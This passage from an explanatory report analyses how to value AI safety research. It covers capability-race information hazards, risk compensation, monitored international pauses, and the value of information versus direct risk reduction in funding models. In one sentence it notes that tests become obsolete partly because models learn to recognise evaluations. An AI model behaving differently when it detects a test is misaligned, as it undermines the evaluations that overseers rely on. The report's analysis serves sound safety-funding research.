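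### Knowing who is ahead

Capability evaluations can show developers how close their rivals are. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, model two developers with different capabilities. Each chooses how much to invest in safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that would harm both but makes winning less likely. They compare three situations:

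- **Unknown:** neither developer knows its own capability or its rival's.
- **Private:** each knows only its own.
- **Public:** both know both.

Making capabilities public can reduce or intensify competition between developers. They compete less when they learn they are far apart, because the leader's position is fairly secure and the laggard has little chance of catching up. But if they learn they are close, they may cut corners on safety to get ahead.

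Which effect is stronger depends on how *decisive* a lead is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that public knowledge was often more dangerous than private knowledge, but in their model the developer with even the slightest advantage was certain to win. Emery and colleagues show that the finding holds only if leads are highly decisive. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps less, so most developers who know how they compare with their rivals invest more in safety. Those who know only their own capability are still willing to take risks, so public knowledge is then often safer.

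Whether a regulator should publish comparisons of developers' models depends partly on what kind of race the developers are in. If the first to reach some capability would gain lasting control of a market, close results could prompt developers to speed up dangerously, and the regulator might do better to keep the results confidential. If several developers can succeed, publication is more likely to help. But secrecy can also do harm, because Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models one source of this secrecy, a lag between developing a capability and deploying it during which rivals can't observe it.

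Emery and colleagues also find that races become more dangerous when overall safety depends more on the loser. Losers tend to be less capable developers that have cut corners, and each developer has less reason to invest in safety if it can rely on the other's investment.

### When safety research enables a bad deployment

Safety research can lead a developer to take risks it would otherwise have avoided, an effect known as *risk compensation*. This harms society if the developer bears only part of the losses from a disaster. In the earlier case, the company loses 1,000 in a disaster and society loses 10,000, so their deployment thresholds are about 9% and 1%.

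If a model has a 15% chance of being dangerous, the company will withhold it. Suppose a new training method halves that chance to 7.5%. The company now deploys the model, with an expected gain of 17.5 for itself and an expected loss of 657.5 for society. The model is safer, but the research has raised the chance of disaster from 0 to 7.5%. A method that removes common, obvious failures could easily have this effect, because those failures may have been what kept the product off the market.

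Information can do the same harm. The next table uses the running example's test at the 10% prior and leaves out the cost of testing.

| Policy | Value to the company | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy without a test | −10 | −910 |
| Deploy after one clean test | 61 | −119 |
| Deploy after two clean, independent tests | 68.9 | 32.9 |

A single test leads the company to deploy a model that society would prefer it to withhold. But at the 5% prior, the same test benefits society, because the company would otherwise have deployed every model. Whether the research helps therefore depends on what would have happened without it.

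That is also the strongest reply to the objection. Even at the 10% prior, a company might deploy an untested model because it feared a rival. If the chance of this was above about 13%, the test would make society better off by preventing a worse deployment. The 15% model is a harder case, since the training method would benefit society only if the company had at least a 46% chance of deploying the original model anyway.

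Regulators can also use the research. If a regulator required two clean results, the release would be worth 32.9 to society instead of −119. The company would not voluntarily buy the second test at a price of 20, because the test adds only 7.9 to the company's expected value, although it adds about 152 to society's. A funder worried about risk compensation may therefore do better to fund more testing, or rules about using the results, than to stop funding tests.

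### Monitoring as an option to halt together

Two rivals may both want to halt but be unable to trust each other. Research on monitoring can help by giving each side a way to check whether the other has stopped. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while neither side is close to deploying. Near the end, monitoring could instead speed the race up, because a country that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

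In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates when a monitored pause could work. Two countries agree to stop advancing their most capable AI but continue safety research. Either could secretly break the agreement, but if inspectors discover this in time, the other can restart its own programme. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6.

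Without monitoring, each country would do better by advancing whatever the other did, so both would race. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to remove the temptation to break the agreement, because the expected payoff from breaking it is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for keeping it. At the start of the pause, this much monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64. Monitoring therefore gives each country an option to halt that is worth 0.64 more than racing.

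This option can expire. The weaker country starts six months behind, and if it cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. But both countries' computing power keeps growing, so after a year of compliance the weaker country would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the visible gap had not changed. Inspectors then have less time to discover cheating, so the countries have to pay for more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them.

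| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Two months' delay before a country can respond | 10.9 |
| Equal, verified safety research in both countries | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never |

Research that halved the cost of monitoring would save each country 0.43 at the start. By month 24 it would be worth 0.60 to each, because without it the pause would already have ended. The research would matter even more between closely matched rivals. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and a pause could begin only if monitoring were cheaper.

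For a pause to hold, each country must also be willing to restart development if it discovers the other cheating. If a race is too dangerous, a country may prefer to stay paused, and a rival that knows this has no reason to comply. When Gan puts the probability of catastrophe in a race at 80%, the threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause can then hold only until month 10.4. Evidence that racing is extremely dangerous can make an agreement harder to enforce, even though it gives both countries more reason to want one.

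These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and on inspectors' findings being truthful and public. The model also counts a temporary loss of the lead as a serious defeat, although in the simulation the original leader would still reach the final level first. It leaves out the danger that inspections could expose military secrets. Even with enough monitoring to remove the temptation to cheat, an attempt to cheat would succeed 68% of the time, so a country that feared an irrational rival would want more monitoring. If each country expects the other to race, both will race no matter how good the monitoring is.

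## Comparing information value with direct risk reduction

A funder choosing between a better test and a safer training method has to value both on the same scale. Decision analysts call the benefit of influencing an uncertain event, rather than only learning about it, the *value of control*. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* notes that analysts long calculated this separately from the value of information, and it treats both observing and controlling as interventions that change the structure of a decision problem. In an influence diagram, a test adds an arrow into the release decision, while safer training adds one into the model's true state.

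In the running example, with its invented payoffs and a 5% prior probability of danger, the company's expected payoff is 45 if it deploys without any research. Perfect control would make every model safe and raise the payoff to 100, so it is worth 55, the most any safety project can be worth for this one decision. Perfect information is worth 50, which is 5 less, because a company that learns its model is dangerous avoids the harm but still has no product to sell.

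### One project under three models

Suppose a project produces a training method that lowers the probability of danger from 5% to 4%, and also supplies the running example's test. A funder could count only the direct effect, only the information, or both. The table also covers a cut from 10% to 9%. (The size of the cut is invented too.)

| | 5% prior, cut to 4% | 10% prior, cut to 9% |
|---|---|---|
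| Expected value without the project | 45 | 0 |
| Value of the direct effect alone | 11 | 1 |
| Value of the test alone | 30.5 | 61 |
| Sum of the separate values | 41.5 | 62 |
| Value of both together | 33.4 | 63.9 |
| Error from adding | 8.1 too high | 1.9 too low |

The error changes direction because the company's default decision changes. At the 5% prior, the company would deploy an untested model, so cutting the probability of danger by one percentage point saves 10 in expected harm and adds 1 in expected benefits. If the company has the test, it already holds back four-fifths of the dangerous models, and the same cut is worth only 2.9. The training method and the test are partial substitutes because each prevents some of the disasters the other would have prevented.

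At the 10% prior, the company would withhold an untested model. Direct risk reduction in the strict sense is then zero, because an unused model does no harm. The training method is worth 1 only because it lowers the risk to 9%, just below the deployment threshold of 9.1%, so the company deploys. If the company has the test, it already deploys the models that pass, and safer training improves those models. The training method is then again worth 2.9, compared with 1 without the test, so the test and the training method each make the other more valuable.

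Adding the separate values of the test and the training method always gives an error equal to the change that training causes in the test's value. The test is worth most when the probability of danger is at the threshold. Safer training lowers that probability, so it reduces the test's value if the prior is below the threshold and raises it if the prior is above, unless the reduction goes too far past the threshold. For example, training that lowered the probability from 10% to 8% would be worth 12 alone, but training and the test together would be worth 66.8, which is 6.2 less than the sum of their separate values. At the 10% prior, the two reinforce each other only if training leaves the probability above about 8.8%.

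When setting a budget, the funder needs to estimate what each project adds to the research the company will already have. Suppose the training method costs 5 and the test costs 20. At the 5% prior, each is worth buying alone, with net values of 6 and 10.5. But buying both has a net value of 8.4, so the funder should buy only the test. At the 10% prior, a training method that cost 2 would not be worth buying alone but would be worth adding to the test.

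### How often the company must respond

These values assume that the company always acts on a flag. If it might not, the test's value at the 5% prior is 30.5 times the probability that it acts, while the direct effect stays at 11.

| Response probability | Test alone | Direct effect alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.5 | 11 | 33.4 |
| 50% | 15.3 | 11 | 22.2 |
| 36% | 11 | 11 | 19.1 |
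| 10% | 3.1 | 11 | 13.2 |
| 0% | 0 | 11 | 11 |

The break-even response probability is 11 / 30.5, or about 36%. Below that, the training method is the better choice if both cost the same. The few public cases of companies responding to warnings are compatible with anything from 19% to 99%, so they don't show whether the test or the training method is worth more. A training method can be worth more than even a test that the company always acts on, but at this prior it would have to lower the danger to about 2.2%.

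The training method also reduces risk only if people act on it, in this case if the company adopts it. If the chance of adoption is 50%, the direct effect is worth 5.5 and the break-even response probability falls to 18%. A funder who accounts for the chance that managers will ignore a test, but assumes that engineers will adopt every new training method, biases the comparison towards direct work.

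Multiplying by the response probability works at the 5% prior because a company that ignores the test deploys the model, as it would have done without the test. It doesn't work at the 10% prior, because the company would have withheld the model without the test but might now deploy it even after a flag. If the company ignored half of the flags, the test would be worth 25.5 instead of 61. If it ignored all of them, the test would be worth −10, because it would have served only as a pretext for deployment.

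### A result that arrives too late

Suppose a funder pays 20 for the test at the 5% prior, expecting it to be worth 30.5. The evaluators need five months, but the company publishes the model's weights after three. Although the test is as accurate as promised, its result comes too late to affect this release, so the funder has lost 20.

If the company only sells access to the model, it can still withdraw the model. Suppose half of the benefits and half of the harm have occurred by the time the result arrives. The test is then worth about 15, which is still less than it cost. If a dangerous model would have done 90% of its damage by then, the result is worthless again, because the company should keep even a flagged model in use. Withdrawing flagged models would prevent 4 in remaining harm but lose 4.75 in remaining benefits.

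A funder who is unsure of the dates can estimate the probability that the test will be ready in time. If a late result is worth nothing, a test that costs 20 is worth funding only if that probability is at least 66%. Any value the test has for the company's next model must be calculated separately, with a new prior and a new estimate of the test's accuracy.

Even a short delay can reduce the value of information when there are several decisions. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of an AI textbook, gives the example of someone who hears a fire alarm and must decide whether to check for smoke and then whether to call the fire department. Knowing whether anyone has tampered with the alarm is worth 1.7 if learned before the first decision, but 1.3 if learned only before the second.

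### What published funding models include

The best-known economic models of how much to spend on AI safety leave out what developers might do with the findings. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a future in which AI may cause extinction with one in which a good outcome is certain but society gives up part of its consumption every year. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption, even using the very low estimate of the risk that they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

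The 10% figure is the price of removing all the risk, like the 55 for perfect control in the running example. It doesn't show what society should pay for a research programme that might remove a little of the risk, or how to divide money between tests and training methods.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) models spending to reduce a one-time risk of extinction that arrives after about ten years. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The model leaves out any learning before the risk arrives and any option to halt the technology. Across 10 million combinations of inputs, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year, but it is zero in a third of them.

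Each of those solutions is for a planner who already knows how large the risk is and how well spending works. A real planner would have to choose without knowing either. The wide spread of answers suggests that finding out could be valuable, though Jones does not calculate that value.

The March 2025 draft also appears to understate the cost of spending about tenfold, because it measures spending against ten years of income but the value of a life against one. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and reduces risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At Jones's figure of $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, returns only about 40 cents. With these inputs, the best level of spending is therefore zero, whereas the draft gives 15.8% of GDP a year.

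With this correction, the case for spending depends more on facts that research could reveal. If the risk were 10%, which is within the range of survey estimates Jones cites, the first dollar would return about $4. Suppose, for illustration, that risks of 1% and 10% are equally likely, and that a government is considering a programme costing 1% of a year's GDP, or $850 per person. The programme's benefits would be worth about $345 per person at the lower risk and $3,450 at the higher one, so its average net gain would be about $1,050. If the government learned the true risk first, it could skip the programme at the lower risk and avoid a loss of about $505 per person. Since there is a 50% chance that the risk is the lower one, the information would be worth about $250 per person.

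In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) studies where a laboratory should find more computing power for safety research. In the main scenario, taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. All of this risk reduction is direct, because safety knowledge reduces the hazard of every later model and no finding leads anyone to stop.

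Gan examines what a regulator would gain by knowing more before fixing how the laboratory divides its computing power. The regulator considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works and chooses the division with the smallest *worst regret*, meaning the largest gap, across those possibilities, between its probability of catastrophe and that of an informed choice. In one case, worst regret is 5.9 percentage points. Knowing whether safety research also speeds up capabilities would reduce this to zero, because it affects how much computing power the regulator can give to safety research, while knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it at all.

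That is consistent with Gan's earlier work on risk ceilings, which concerned a different decision. In the earlier work, evidence about the productivity of safety research determined whether a regulator could keep its promises. In this paper, productivity hardly affects which division of computing power is best, although it has a large effect on how much risk remains. Gan also warns that the exercise does not show what measuring productivity is worth in general, because it leaves out noisy evidence and rules that change over time.

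Some models do include a later decision, but a funder makes it. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder that divides its money between research and influence over AI development. Shortly before AGI arrives, the funder may hear a "fire alarm" and can then spend some of its remaining money. An alarm raises the discounted probability of success by 36% if it lets the funder spend 10% of its money over six months, and by 56% if it lets the funder spend 20% over a year.

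These gains are large, but they depend on the funder having saved some money. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive could also be valuable in this model. If making AGI safe is hard, the funder should spend about 35% of its capital a year when AGI is likely around 2030, but only about 8% when it is likely around 2040. However, the model leaves out the value of research that leads a developer to hold a system back, because Cook and Corlouer define the stock of research as the ability to make AGI go well given complete control over the system, except for the power to delay its deployment indefinitely.

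Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a model in 2023 that comes close to having the right structure for this comparison. One part values research by how much money it moves to better projects, and allows for research that finds nothing or that nobody adopts. For example, a $1 million study that moved $20 million to work that was 10% more effective would gain the equivalent of $2 million, so it would break even if the finding had a 50% chance of adoption. But this part covers only global health and animal welfare. The model puts work on existential risk in another part, where a project directly lowers the risk or accidentally raises it.

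The same gap affects real donations. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donors' money among causes, including global catastrophic risks. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, how much a project can reduce extinction risk is an uncertain assumption, and the model does not yet cover work that aims to improve giving decisions.

| Model | What the money does | Later decision |
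|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | Removes the risk entirely | None |
| Jones | Lowers a one-time risk | None |
| Gan | Lowers the hazard of later AI models | None that responds to findings |
| Rethink Priorities | Lowers or raises the risk for some decades | None for AI; donors can move money in health and animal welfare |
| Cook and Corlouer | Builds up research and influence | Funder spends more after an alarm |
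| Barrett | Pays for research, then a safety measure | Funder chooses the measure after the research |

Barrett most clearly models the decision about whether to gather information, but not for AI. The framework also leaves out "decision sequentiality", so it covers only one choice. None of the six works includes a developer that sees a result and then decides whether to release a system. One reason may be that, as Jackson and colleagues observe, most analyses of catastrophic AI risk remain qualitative, which makes them hard to use even for ranking safety measures.

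### Why direct-only models undervalue research

Leaving out later decisions amounts to setting the response probability at zero. That is a strong claim about how companies behave, not a cautious one, and the few public cases contradict it. A rough estimate would be more accurate than zero. In the running example at the 5% prior, a response probability of 50% would raise the project's value from 11 to 22.2.

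The omission also distorts the ranking of projects, because it does not lower all scores by the same proportion. Pure tests score zero, so a funder who relies on a direct-only model will always choose a slightly useful training method over an excellent test. The funder also can't use the direct-only model to choose between a test that catches 80% of dangerous AI models and one that catches 20%.

The direct-only score undervalues the project most when a company would withhold its model without further evidence. At the 10% prior, that score is 1, while the project's full value is 63.9. Most of the full value is the benefit of deploying models that turn out to be safe. A funder who cares only about reducing risk would not count that benefit. For such a funder, the argument is strongest when the company would otherwise deploy.

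### Why information value can be inflated

The same calculation can instead overstate the value of information if the analyst assumes an ideal decision-maker. A real company may misjudge a test's accuracy or ignore losses to other people. Multiplying by the response probability does not correct for this, because it can shrink a positive value but cannot make it negative. In the earlier case where society bears ten times the company's loss from a disaster, at the 10% prior the test is worth 61 to the company and −119 to society. The analyst has to model what the company will do after each result, then value the outcomes by the funder's standards.

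Double counting is harder to notice. Suppose an expert estimates that an evaluation programme will lower the chance of a disaster from 5% to 1%, an estimate that already assumes the company will withhold flagged models. If an analyst adds 30.5 for information to the 40 in expected harm prevented, the total of 70.5 counts the benefit of withholding those models twice. Here the total exceeds the limit of 55, which reveals the mistake, but a smaller double count could stay below the limit.

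Two teams can also claim the same benefit. At the 5% prior, two independent tests with the running example's accuracy are worth about 31 together, although each is worth 30.5 alone. If only one test flags the model, the evidence is just too weak to justify withholding it, so the second test seldom improves the decision. Double counting is also possible in the fire-alarm example, where a sensor that detected tampering would inform both decisions but would be worth at most 1.7, not the sum of 1.7 and 1.3.

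Proposals can also overstate a test's value by assuming that it will inform every future release. Tests become obsolete, companies fail and models learn to recognise evaluations. If there is a 50% chance after each release that the test will no longer be useful, its total value at the 5% prior is only 61, even over an infinite series of releases. If the chance is 10%, the total is 305. The result depends almost entirely on how long the test remains useful, so a proposal should state its estimate of that period.

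The value of information can be small even in models with many future choices. In Bostrom's timing model, for example, repeated tests raise expected utility by at most 3.6%.

These objections are good reasons to lower the estimate for a particular project, sometimes to zero or below, but the model should still include the later decision. Without it, the analyst can't check whether the company would respond, whether the result would come in time, or whether the estimate counts a benefit twice.

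### Judging a funding claim

A funder can test a claim about the value of information with six questions:

1. **Which decision could the result change?** "It will inform AI policy" is too vague to value. "Whether the company releases this model in March" is specific enough.
2. **Whose decision is it?** The proposal should name the person or body with the authority to act, and the funder should check whether they bear the losses that the funder cares about.
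3. **By when must they decide?** The result has to arrive before the company commits itself, with enough time for someone to read it and act.
4. **What result would change the decision, and to what?** The funder can ask the decision-maker before the study begins. If they cannot name such a result, the study probably has no value for that decision.
5. **How accurate is the result?** The funder needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, measured under conditions like those of the decision.
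6. **What happens without the project?** The answer should cover the company's default decision, the other tests it will have and whether someone else would pay. Rethink Priorities notes that one funder's grant can attract other funders or displace them, and that data on what they would otherwise have done are scarce.

Suppose an applicant uses the 5% prior and claims the full value of 30.5 for a test that costs 20. The funder finds a 75% chance that the result will arrive in time, a 50% chance that the company will act on a flag, and a 20% chance that someone else will run an equally good test. If these chances are independent, the test is worth about 30.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 9, less than half its cost. If the company agreed in advance to wait for the result and act on it, the value would rise to about 24. The funder could make that agreement a condition of the grant.
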